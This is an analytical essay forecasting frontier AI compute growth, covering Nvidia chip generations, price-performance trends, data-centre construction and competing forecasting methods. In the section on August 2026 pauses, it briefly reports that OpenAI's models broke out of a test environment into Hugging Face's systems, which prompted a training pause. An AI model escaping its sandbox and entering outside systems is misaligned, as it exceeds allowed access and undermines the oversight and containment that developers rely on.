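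Rubin is 1.6x as fast as the GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic but 3.5x as fast in 8-bit, so the choice of format can greatly change the measured improvement. The 8-bit figure is probably the better guide to Rubin's usefulness now, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says 8-bit formats are widely used both for running models and for training them at major laboratories. Nvidia projects that training one kind of large model will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200s, a fourfold reduction that is closer to the 8-bit ratio.

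Chips cannot keep getting faster for long by using shorter numbers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and have little or no room to go further. Moving from 32 bits to 8 makes a chip roughly 4x as fast, or 15% faster a year if spread over a decade. Anyone who forecasts by extending the old trend is assuming that something else will replace this gain.

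### Did yearly releases speed up progress?

Suppose chips improve 2.5x with each two-year generation, or 1.58x a year, and chipmakers then switch to yearly releases. If the release schedule determines the rate of improvement, each release should still bring 2.5x, and growth should rise to 2.5x a year. If technology determines it, each release should bring only 1.58x, leaving annual growth unchanged.

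Nvidia has made two releases since the GB200. The GB300 came about six months later, with more memory and 1.5x the 4-bit speed but no gain in the speeds or bandwidth listed in the table. Rubin followed 16 months after that, so the full generation from the GB200 to Rubin took about 22 months, only about four months less than the previous one. The next full generation, Feynman, should enter mass production in the second half of 2028, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor*, a Turkish news report. That would put Nvidia's full generations in 2024, 2026 and 2028, with smaller releases between them.

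At the old pace, chips would have improved about 2.3x over those 22 months, while two full-sized steps would have given 6.25x. The actual gains were 1.6x in 16-bit speed, 2.4x in bandwidth and 3.5x in 8-bit speed. These gains are strong evidence against the simplest version of the expectations view, in which announcing releases twice as often produces twice as many full-sized steps.

A smaller effect is still possible. Annual growth in 8-bit speed nearly doubled after the switch, and growth in bandwidth rose somewhat, but growth in 16-bit speed fell by almost half. Nvidia devoted more of the chip to short number formats, so the acceleration in 8-bit speed may partly reflect a shift in priorities that it cannot repeat many times.

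Higher spending could also explain the faster growth in 8-bit speed. Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion for August to October 2026, up 57% in a year. This figure includes costs other than research, but it means that the company increased its budget as well as changing its timetable. Even if the faster growth continues, the timetable might not be the reason.

### How fast computation is getting cheaper

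Estimates of price-performance growth differ mainly in the chips and years they cover. Small differences in annual growth become large over a decade.

| What the estimate covers | Growth per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip generations since the early 2010s** | 1.32x | 16x |
| **Epoch AI's long-run trend, as of 2025** | 1.39x | 27x |
| **Chips bought from 2023 to 2025** | 1.49x | 54x |

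The highest estimate depends heavily on the switch to Blackwell chips, which made up about 20% of spending in Epoch AI's data in the last quarter of 2024 and 60% two quarters later. The GB200 gave about 2.1x as much performance per dollar as the H100 did in 2023. Over the 2.2 years between their first sales, that is 1.42x a year, close to the longer trend. The GB300's 4-bit speed also raises the 1.49x estimate. I would therefore use about 1.4x a year for a long-term forecast unless there is a specific reason to expect faster progress.

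The higher rate can be tested once Rubin's price is known. To stay on a trend of 1.49x a year from the GB200, Rubin could cost up to about $62,000 if buyers value its 8-bit speed. If they value only its 16-bit speed, it would have to cost less than $29,000, which is below the price of the chip it replaces.

### Where the gains come from

Transistor counts can be used to roughly separate the sources of the gain in speed. The A100 had 54 billion transistors, the H100 80 billion and the GB200 208 billion on two dies. According to Wccftech, Rubin has 336 billion, also on two main dies. All of these dies are close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so a rise in transistors per die mostly reflects higher density.

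| Source of 16-bit speed | A100 to H100 | H100 to GB200 | GB200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More transistors per die** | 1.5x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| **More dies per package** | None | 2x | None |
| **More speed per transistor (design and clock speed)** | 2.1x | None | None |
| **Total** | 3.2x | 2.5x | 1.6x |

Over the whole period, 16-bit speed rose nearly 13-fold. On a logarithmic scale, density accounts for a little under half of this increase, and packaging and design for a little over a quarter each. Design accounts for more of the increase in 8-bit speed, because it also made 8-bit speed per transistor about 2.2 times as high in Rubin as in the GB200.

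These shares do not apply to price, because a second die adds cost as well as speed. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that memory costs about $2,900 and packaging $1,100, while the logic dies that do the calculations account for less than 15% of the manufacturing cost. Moore's argument about the cost of silicon therefore applies directly to only a small part of the cost of such a chip, although denser logic still helps buyers get more computing from the same package and data centre.

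Profit is a much larger part of the price. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put Nvidia's gross margin on the H100 above 85%, and Epoch AI estimates a margin of about 80% for the B200. A chip sells for 6.7 times its manufacturing cost at an 85% margin and five times at 80%. That drop in margin alone would improve price-performance 1.33x, or nearly 40% of Blackwell's 2.1x gain on a logarithmic scale. The other 1.6x would come from lower manufacturing costs per operation, through some mixture of density, design and packaging.

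This division is uncertain because the two margins come from different analysts. The estimate for the B200 leaves out research costs, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia probably earns lower margins on the complete systems that bring in most of its Blackwell revenue. But even a rough calculation shows that forecasters should not attribute all of the price-performance gain to technology.

Google's costs suggest how much further prices could fall. The TPU v6e gives about 2.5x as much performance per dollar as the GB300, mainly because Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than buying from Nvidia. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculated that eliminating avoidable chip margins, which make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system, would take 2.8 years off the roughly 22 needed for another 2,000-fold increase.

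An older forecast, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, divided the expected gains differently. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she expected a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years, or 1.28x a year. Transistors would contribute 3x and chip design, including lower precision, 6x. Spreading research costs over longer product lives, lower sale prices and economies of scale would each contribute 2x. Transistors per die have already risen 3.1x from the A100 to Rubin, but she was forecasting the cost of computation, and the newer dies cost more to make.

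### How the timetable commits suppliers and buyers

Nvidia's release dates matter most to the suppliers that have to invest before a chip is ready. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor, and almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the memory and processor using a packaging process called CoWoS. Each supplier needs to know when the others will expand capacity, as did the toolmakers that once followed the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

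Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. If memory prices rose by half, a B200 would cost about 23% more to make. Its price would rise by the same proportion if Nvidia kept its percentage margin, but by only about 5% if Nvidia kept the same dollar profit per chip.

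Unlike the old ITRS, Nvidia backs its timetable with orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. The latest increase was mainly for several years' supply of memory. Nvidia expects $203 billion of the total to fall due in the fiscal year ending in January 2028 and $92 billion the year after. The company may also help suppliers pay for expansion in advance.

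Like a large chipmaker's orders for new machines, these contracts set a date and help pay for the work, so the effects of expectations and spending are hard to separate. They also make delays expensive for Nvidia, which would still owe money for parts if the chip that needs them were late.

Buyers commit early too. In November 2025 Nvidia said it foresaw half a trillion dollars of revenue from Blackwell and Rubin through the end of 2026, according to Converge Digest, although Rubin did not ship in volume until nearly a year later. Customers have to prepare buildings, power and cooling before the chips arrive. This was easier for Rubin because its rack design is based on Blackwell's. Nvidia says its largest customers got Rubin systems working in about a month, half the time Blackwell took.

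Forecasters need to distinguish the date a chip is announced as in production from the date it ships in volume. Nvidia confirmed in January 2026 that Rubin was in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. In March Nvidia (2026) announced "full production", and in May Nvidia (2026) said that production shipments would start in the fall. The first quarter of production shipments was August to October, when Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion. A forecast that treated the March announcement as the start of volume shipments would have been about half a year early.

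### Delays and smaller steps

*Nvidia's Christmas Present* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) attributes Blackwell's multiple delays to problems with the silicon, the packaging and the backplane that connects the chips in a rack. During the delays, customers bought more of the previous generation. In Epoch AI's data, spending on the H100 and the similar H200 rose from $18.9 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to $23 billion in the third. The same money would have bought about 1.9 times as much computing power if Blackwell had been available, so the delay affected computing power much more than sales.

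Rubin came close to its timetable. TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab* reported that Nvidia planned volume production for the second half of 2026, and Nvidia shipped within that window. In July, an analyst quoted in Benzinga's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Hardware Rollout May Be Slightly Delayed* (2026) expected a slight delay because of problems with the chips' heat lids and with approval of SK Hynix's new HBM4 memory, but thought Nvidia would make up for it by selling more Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware had earlier covered a report that Nvidia's demand for faster memory had delayed HBM4, which Nvidia denied.

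Rubin's specification changed more than its launch date, so a record of launch dates alone would not show how the chip changed. Nvidia gave its memory bandwidth as 13 terabytes per second in March 2025 and 22 at the launch in January 2026, but the product page now lists 19.2. The chip therefore arrived on time with about 13% less bandwidth than Nvidia promised at launch, though still much more than it first announced.

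Rubin Ultra, the next release, has had more serious trouble. Nvidia planned it for 2027 with four processor dies in one package, twice as many as Rubin. Citing unnamed sources, Ohara (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相* that the base of the package warped and broke the connections to the dies. A second prototype also failed, and Nvidia dropped the four-die design. Rubin Ultra was missing from the roadmap slide Nvidia showed in June 2026.

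Nvidia also planned a new rack, Kyber, to connect more of these chips. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis' claim that problems with a large circuit board had delayed the rack from 2027, and that customers had objected to a stopgap design. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay and that suppliers in Taiwan expected no change to the chip roadmap. In November 2026 Nvidia still described its roadmap as "on track".

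Nvidia announced another planned chip, Rubin CPX, in 2025 with ordinary graphics memory, but did not mention it at its main conference in 2026. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* reports an analyst's claim that the chip will arrive in early 2027 with HBM4 memory instead, which would probably require a new design.

Adding dies to a package supplied most of Blackwell's gain in speed, but if Ohara is right, it will be harder the second time. This is the kind of physical obstacle that the technology view predicts, and Nvidia did not overcome it in time despite its money and a published date. Ohara also reports that Nvidia is moving the name Rubin Ultra to a different arrangement of existing chips. A product called Rubin Ultra could therefore still appear on schedule in 2027 without the increase in speed that forecasters had expected.

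## Frontier training compute: data centres built in stages

A new chip adds little to the largest training runs until someone has installed tens of thousands of copies in a building with enough power. Epoch AI measures the resulting growth by fitting a line to the training compute of many models, while Vladimir Nesov looks at the few training systems that were the largest of their day. Their average growth rates agree once one allows for longer training runs. But the line doesn't show the individual purchases that produced the growth, the latest of which cost more than five times as much as the one before.

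### A line through many models

In 2024 Epoch AI fitted trends to models it calls notable, by criteria such as more than 1,000 citations, a record score on a recognised benchmark or many users. Their training compute grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Epoch AI also tried three more complicated paths: an exponential whose growth rate changes once, one that can also jump at that point, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. It compared each with a plain exponential using the Bayesian information criterion, a score much like the one Burg and Ausubel used for Intel's chips. The table gives each path's score minus the plain exponential's, so a negative number favours the more complicated path.

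| Models | One change of rate | Jump and change of rate | Ever-faster growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All notable models** | +6 | +9 | +3 | 4.1x since 2010 |
| **Ten largest at each release** | −21 | −19 | +39 | 4.2x since 2018 |
| **All notable language models** | +10 | +12 | +11 | 9.5x since 2017 |
| **Ten largest language models** | −15 | −16 | +19 | 5.0x since mid-2020 |

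The plain exponential narrowly fit best for notable models as a whole. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data, the two paths with a break won in 42% and 46% of them. For the ten largest models, a path with a slowdown in about 2018 won every time. The plain exponential therefore fits the field as a whole better than it fits the frontier, the subject of most compute forecasts.

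The size of that slowdown depends on whether the comparison includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing programs that used far more compute than other models of their time. Epoch AI left them out of the comparison in the table because most of their compute went into simulating games. With them included, growth since 2018 falls to 3.3x a year.

Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early developers ran experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed. They could therefore increase training compute quickly until about 10^22 FLOP, when they began to need large dedicated clusters. If so, growth slowed because developers had used up the spare capacity, and it has since depended on how fast companies can build new clusters.

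These tests could not have detected growth in repeated steps. Each path allowed only one break, with at least ten models on either side, whereas a company that upgraded every two years would have had seven breaks since 2010. Companies also upgrade at different times, which smooths the combined data. When Epoch AI looked at Google DeepMind's largest models alone, a path with a jump scored much better than the plain exponential. But it was no better at predicting models left out of the fit, so Epoch AI kept the exponential.

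Epoch AI also checked how well its trend would have predicted GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 4x a year gives 1×10^25 FLOP by March 2023, compared with an estimated 2×10^25 for GPT-4. That is a good match, but the 4x rate was estimated partly from the models it is supposed to predict. Data from before GPT-3 gave 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones. Those rates predict between about 8×10^24 and 7×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, nearly a ninefold range after less than three years.

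### Three systems and two steps

Nesov's description in *Slowdown After 2028* uses only three training systems and a projection. He estimates the compute of the largest model each system could train by assuming that the system runs for three and a half months at 40% of its peak speed.

| Year | Chips | Speed per chip (FLOP/s) | Speed of system (FLOP/s) | Cost | Largest model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
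| **2022** | 24,000 A100s | 0.3×10^15 | 7.2×10^18 | – | 2×10^25 |
| **2024** | 100,000 H100s | 1×10^15 | 1×10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3×10^26 |
| **2026** | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 2.5×10^15 | 1.1×10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4×10^27 |
| **2028 (projected)** | – | – | 1.5×10^22 | $140 billion | 5×10^28 |

The first step multiplied the speed of the largest system by 14 and the second by 11, or about 3.5x a year over the four years. In the first step, developers used 4.2x as many chips, each 3.3x as fast. In the second, they used about 4.5x as many, each 2.5x as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in the number of chips accounts for a little under 60% of the growth.

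That share rises if one counts dies instead of chips. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies, so the second step brought 9x as many dies, each only 1.25x as fast. Counted this way, the increase in the number of dies accounts for about 70% of the four years' growth.

Epoch AI's rate of 5x a year for frontier language models is higher than Nesov's 3.55x because it counts the operations in a whole training run, and Epoch AI finds that the length of runs has grown about 1.4x a year. Multiplying 3.55 by 1.4 gives 5.0. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer in about 2027. Growth in training compute would then fall to roughly 3.6x a year, even if construction continued at the same pace.

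Developers could make up some of the difference by training one model in several data centres. OpenAI has already done this with GPT 4.5. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the compute for that model "was not available as part of one cluster" (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). The size of the largest single site is therefore only a rough limit on the largest run.

Three systems are even weaker evidence for a trend than the five points behind Moore's first line. The steps are also less abrupt than they look in the table. Nesov points out in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that Nvidia's first large Blackwell racks came out in 2024, but companies only finished building gigawatt-scale systems from them in 2026. Factories and construction crews take months or years to produce everything such a site needs, so perhaps the first fifth is running well before the rest. A fifth of the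 2026 system would already be about twice as fast as the whole 2024 one, so a developer could start a record-breaking run long before the site is complete.

### The argument for a slowdown after 2028

The cost of the largest system rose about 2.35x a year between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, the next system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and the one after it $770 billion in 2030. In 2025, Nesov thought a $140 billion system was just about plausible, but a $770 billion one was not unless AI had become far more capable and commercially successful by 2030. If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only 1.4x a year, as computation became cheaper.

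The $770 billion figure looks slightly less implausible beside the industry's current spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the whole industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Nesov assumes that a training system can absorb two years of a company's capital spending, so one company would have to raise about $385 billion a year for the 2030 system. That is more than a third of the industry total, which is already almost 1% of world output and takes most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies that pay for it.

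People who replied to Nesov suggested several reasons growth might stay faster. One was that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, which Nesov had estimated would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by at most 2.8 years. A later reply put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data centre, which would reduce that gain to less than a year. Nesov added that if chips became cheaper soon, the slowdown would be sharper, because developers would still spend the $140 billion but get more computing power for it before 2029, leaving less to gain afterwards.

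Another commenter started from the supply of chips instead of money, and divided the growth of the largest training runs into three factors:

1.35 (speed per area of silicon) × 1.65 (area of AI chips made) × 1.5 (share used in one run) ≈ 3.3x a year.

This is close to Nesov's rate, but the second and third factors have limits. According to the commenter, AI chips used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so their makers could expand by taking over existing production lines. Once those run out, further growth requires new factories. The share of the world's chips used in one training run cannot exceed 100%. Allowing for both limits, the commenter expected long-term growth of about 1.56x a year, with 1.3x from more chips and 1.2x from better ones.

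Nesov replied that one company's share of the world's chips is a ratio of two unrelated numbers and a poor guide to its budget, unless that share is extreme. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that it may become extreme. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, together they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

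The world total may not even triple each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total in use will eventually grow at the same rate. Two companies with a combined 20% share, whose computing power grows 4x a year, would then need more than the entire world supply after about three and a half years, during 2029. This is close to Nesov's date, although his calculation starts from money rather than chips. Epoch AI calculates that after that point, frontier developers could keep growing 4x a year only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year.

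Whether spending keeps growing depends mostly on revenue. Nesov based his estimate on what today's largest technology companies earn from products that are mildly useful to almost everyone, on the order of $100 billion a year. That would let each leading company fund a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings and power. If AI could do a substantial part of human work, its potential revenue would be better compared with the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year.

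He also compared AI with the dot-com bubble, whose largest projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 money. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. If AI followed that pattern, the largest training system of 2050 might cost $840 billion, and the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete in about 2045 instead of 2050.

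A commenter objected that nobody can estimate such a market in advance, and that investors decide how much to spend next from what the last round earned. Those earnings are a better guide to the next few years, and the early evidence has favoured more spending. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. If growth continued at that pace, which nobody expects, the $100 billion that Nesov associated with a mildly useful product could be a low estimate of what a leading company earns.

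The slowdown might also be more gradual than Nesov's figures suggest. His 1.4x applies to a developer that replaces its whole system every two years for the same money. Suppose that the industry's annual purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5x a year, that spending then stops growing, and that nobody retires old chips. The total in use would still grow about 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third, and its growth rate would slowly approach 1.4x. The slowdown would affect a developer that could train across old and new sites later than one that needed a single new system.

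### What companies have built since

Epoch AI measures data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power. In these units, Nesov's 2026 system comes to about 1.1 million and his 2028 system to 15 million.

His first forecast was good. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI was Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about a third more than he predicted. He had expected OpenAI's system at Abilene in Texas to be the largest, but the owner doesn't matter to a forecast of how large the frontier system would be.

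Nesov's figure of 15 million H100-equivalents for 2028 looks too high. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028, a quarter of that number. Someone could build a larger site in the remaining 11 months, but the growth in capacity from Colossus 2 to Hyperion is only about 2.2x a year. At that rate, the largest site would have fewer than 8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028.

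In the discussion under his essay, Nesov wrote that he had heard too little talk of 5-gigawatt sites to be confident that anyone would finish one in 2028. He thought 2-gigawatt sites were more likely that year, with 5-gigawatt sites following between 2029 and 2031. A delay from 2028 to 2030 would cut growth over this step from about 3.7x a year to about 1.9x, even without a shortage of money.

The companies' total capacity has grown faster than the largest site. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, a developer willing to train across several sites could use 5 gigawatts to train one model in 2028 without a 5-gigawatt site, but it would have to divert those chips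 from serving customers and running experiments.

### When the largest run falls behind the hardware

More hardware does not always lead to a larger training run. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, yet GPT-5, released that year, was probably trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier version had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern.

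Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in method. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge body of text and then post-train it on particular skills. Until 2024, they typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New ways of training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could perform equally well with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

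This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but it had the chips to do the same on a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked time. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more specialised data, and competitors were pressuring OpenAI to release something. Its spending on research computing still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, because the money not spent on the final run went to experiments.

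So the most capable models were no longer the ones trained with the most compute. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs were growing 5x a year. Forecasts of the best model's training compute based on either Epoch AI's line or Nesov's systems would have been badly wrong.

Epoch AI predicted that the gap would close. Developers were increasing post-training compute perhaps tenfold every four months, so it would soon match pre-training compute, and further progress would again need bigger runs. This seems to have happened. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run, which used more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says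 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

Astra's cluster was still about a quarter of the size of the system Nesov had described for 2026. The rest may follow, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that another 400,000 GPUs, about the size of Nesov's system, were "coming online next". But The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he gave no date or place for them. His post was also loosely worded, and read literally it could mean 100,000 racks of 72 chips each, or 7.2 million chips, far more than anyone has used for training.

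Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much compute Astra took. On Nesov's assumptions, 100,000 Blackwell chips would perform about 9×10^26 operations in three and a half months. The same chips running for nine months with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their speed, would perform about 5×10^27. Extending Epoch AI's older trend of 4x to 5x growth a year from GPT-4 to September 2026 gives 2.5×10^27 to 5.3×10^27. Astra was therefore on trend only if its training run was long, used low-precision arithmetic or used many more chips than OpenAI disclosed.

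The same gap affects the trend estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges having had little data on closed frontier models since early 2025, and the largest training run it lists is still Grok 4. Its figure of 5x annual growth in training compute is the best public estimate for the period since 2020, but it is weak evidence about 2026. It is now easier to check how many chips companies have installed than how much compute they used to train any one model.

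### The pauses of August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed training runs for which it already had chips and money. After its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning, the main form of post-training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to strengthen its safeguards, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and other research continued. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

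OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

These delays have little effect on a trend of 5x a year. A two-week delay leaves a developer about 6% below the trend line, and a month's delay leaves it about 13% below. The uncertainty about a single closed model's compute is much larger. A delayed run, unlike Intel's 10 nm process, can also catch up, because construction continues during the pause and the run can start on more chips than it would have had without the delay.

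The pauses matter mainly as evidence about who decides the pace of growth. OpenAI changed its plans because its own safety rules required it to, not because of a problem with the chips or a shortage of money. None of the three views of hardware progress includes such a cause. A year-long pause would also matter for the trend itself, because by the end of it the largest runs would be five times smaller than the trend implied.

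### Is there a roadmap for data centres?

Because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, a company that wants one in late 2028 has to commit to it by late 2026. The company has the same problem as the chipmakers in the coordination game. Chips that arrive before the power connection lose value while they sit unused, and a finished building without chips earns no rent. Everyone involved needs to plan for the same date, and for the largest sites the contracts set that date.

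These contracts are firmer than the old semiconductor roadmap. OpenAI has a 10-gigawatt agreement with Nvidia, and Anthropic signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google in April 2026. But these are separate deals between particular companies, and much of their content is private. No committee adds them up or checks whether the power, memory and buildings will be ready in the same year.

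They also don't seem to start from an expected growth rate, as the roadmap did when it worked backwards from Moore's law. OpenAI's capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and a company that planned by extrapolating past growth would aim for that. Epoch AI reads OpenAI's own forecast as nearer 12 gigawatts. This is some evidence that the plan reflects what OpenAI thinks it can finance and build, though one company's forecast cannot settle the question.

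Shared expectations matter more for the funding. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web. Nvidia is therefore helping to pay for the demand it expects, which makes the expectation partly self-fulfilling. This arrangement also makes data-centre plans fragile, because a fall in confidence would reduce both the customers' funds and Nvidia's ability to replace them at once.

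However, customers are also paying for this compute, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI attributes the rise largely to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. If companies were holding back to match a shared timetable, chips would not be this scarce. Rising prices suggest that the industry is building about as fast as it can, and that a more ambitious timetable would not speed it up much.

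Public announcements are a useful but incomplete guide to these plans. Nesov relied on them when he doubted the 5-gigawatt sites, but he noted that nobody had clearly signalled in 2023 that a 1-gigawatt site would exist in 2026. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, an earlier forecast, predicted that land and energy rules and construction times would hold back the growth of GPU clusters. Companies have since built sites of around a gigawatt in about two years. GPT-5's training compute did fall short of the old pattern, but this was because training methods changed, a reason the forecast had not given.

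Developers, investors and chip suppliers could all change the timetable, but their decisions would take effect at very different speeds. A developer can stop a training run the same day. If investors lost confidence, the largest sites would be little affected for a year or two, because builders would probably finish most of the work already under way. Chip suppliers fall in between, since a late rack design delays the sites planned around it but leaves older chips on sale.

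Governments have so far had little say. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, it notified the White House voluntarily, an official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since written that he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common.

If one developer slows down, its chips need not sit idle, because a competitor can rent them to train or serve its own models. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the entire data centre, and part of Colossus 2, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. If a single developer paused for a long time, its landlords could likewise rent the capacity it gave up to other developers, and the industry's total compute would hardly change. But if all the leading developers paused together, nobody would be left to rent that much capacity,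 and suppliers would have reason to cut the orders that determine how many chips exist two years later.

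## Forecasting compute with a trend, a schedule and a budget

Orders placed in 2026 largely determine which AI data centres will exist in 2028, but hardly anyone has ordered anything for 2030 yet. The three views of hardware progress therefore give similar forecasts for 2028 and very different ones for 2030. To compare them, suppose a forecaster wants to predict the FLOP/s of the largest training system in mid-2028 and mid-2030.

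### One question, three methods

The starting point is 1.1×10^21 FLOP/s in mid-2026, as Nesov expected. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 would have the same speed in 16-bit arithmetic from July, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. By November the site had 1.5 million. Growth of 3.55x a year would have brought it to about 1.7 million, so starting from the November figure would lower the trend forecasts by only a tenth.

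The trend method extends the past growth rate. It fits the view that hardware trends reflect technology, although most of this rate comes from spending. Growth of 3.55x a year from 2026 gives 1.4×10^22 FLOP/s in 2028 and 1.7×10^23 FLOP/s in 2030.

The schedule method bases its forecast on the system firms are preparing for, and assumes that compute stays constant until that system opens. Nesov's projected system for 2028 has 1.5×10^22 FLOP/s, 13.6 times as much as the previous one. If it slips by a year, the 2028 value stays at the previous system's level. With a 30% chance of a slip, the average forecast for 2028 is 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s, but the actual value would be either 40% higher or a tenth of that. A year's delay matters much less on a smooth trend, where it divides the forecast by only 3.55.

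The budget method multiplies what a developer can spend by the computing speed each dollar buys. Suppose the cost of a system rises to $140 billion in 2028, as Nesov projected, and then stays flat while price-performance improves by 1.4x a year. A system in 2030 would then reach 2.9×10^22 FLOP/s.

| Method | Mid-2028 (FLOP/s) | Mid-2030 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trend** | 1.4×10^22 | 1.7×10^23 |
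| **Schedule, step on time** | 1.5×10^22 | No step announced |
| **Schedule, step a year late** | 1.1×10^21 | 1.5×10^22, from 2029 |
| **Budget** | 1.5×10^22 | 2.9×10^22 |

The agreement for 2028 would be much stronger evidence if the forecasts were independent. Nesov got his 2028 system by extending the growth in spending for two more years, so the schedule and budget forecasts both depend on the trend. His figure is also slightly high. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, $140 billion buys about 1.2×10^22 FLOP/s in 2028.

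By 2030 the trend forecast is six times the budget forecast. Nearly all of the difference arises because the trend method assumes that spending on the largest system keeps growing after 2028, while the budget method assumes that this growth stops. A system on the trend line would cost $770 billion in 2030 at the rate Nesov used for spending, or about $1 trillion if price-performance improves only 1.4x a year.

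A factor of six is still smaller than the uncertainty about the trend. Epoch AI fitted a line to the largest data centre at each date since August 2024 and found growth of 3.3x a year. It then refitted the line 1,000 times, adding random errors to the data each time, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the growth rate were 2.3x and 5.1x a year. Those rates would give 3.1×10^22 and 7.4×10^23 FLOP/s in 2030, which differ by a factor of about 24. The lower figure is almost the same as the budget forecast.

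### Between the steps

Epoch AI also listed the sites it expected to hold the record up to early 2028, which gives a dated schedule to compare with its smooth curve. The table shows both as they stood in June 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents.

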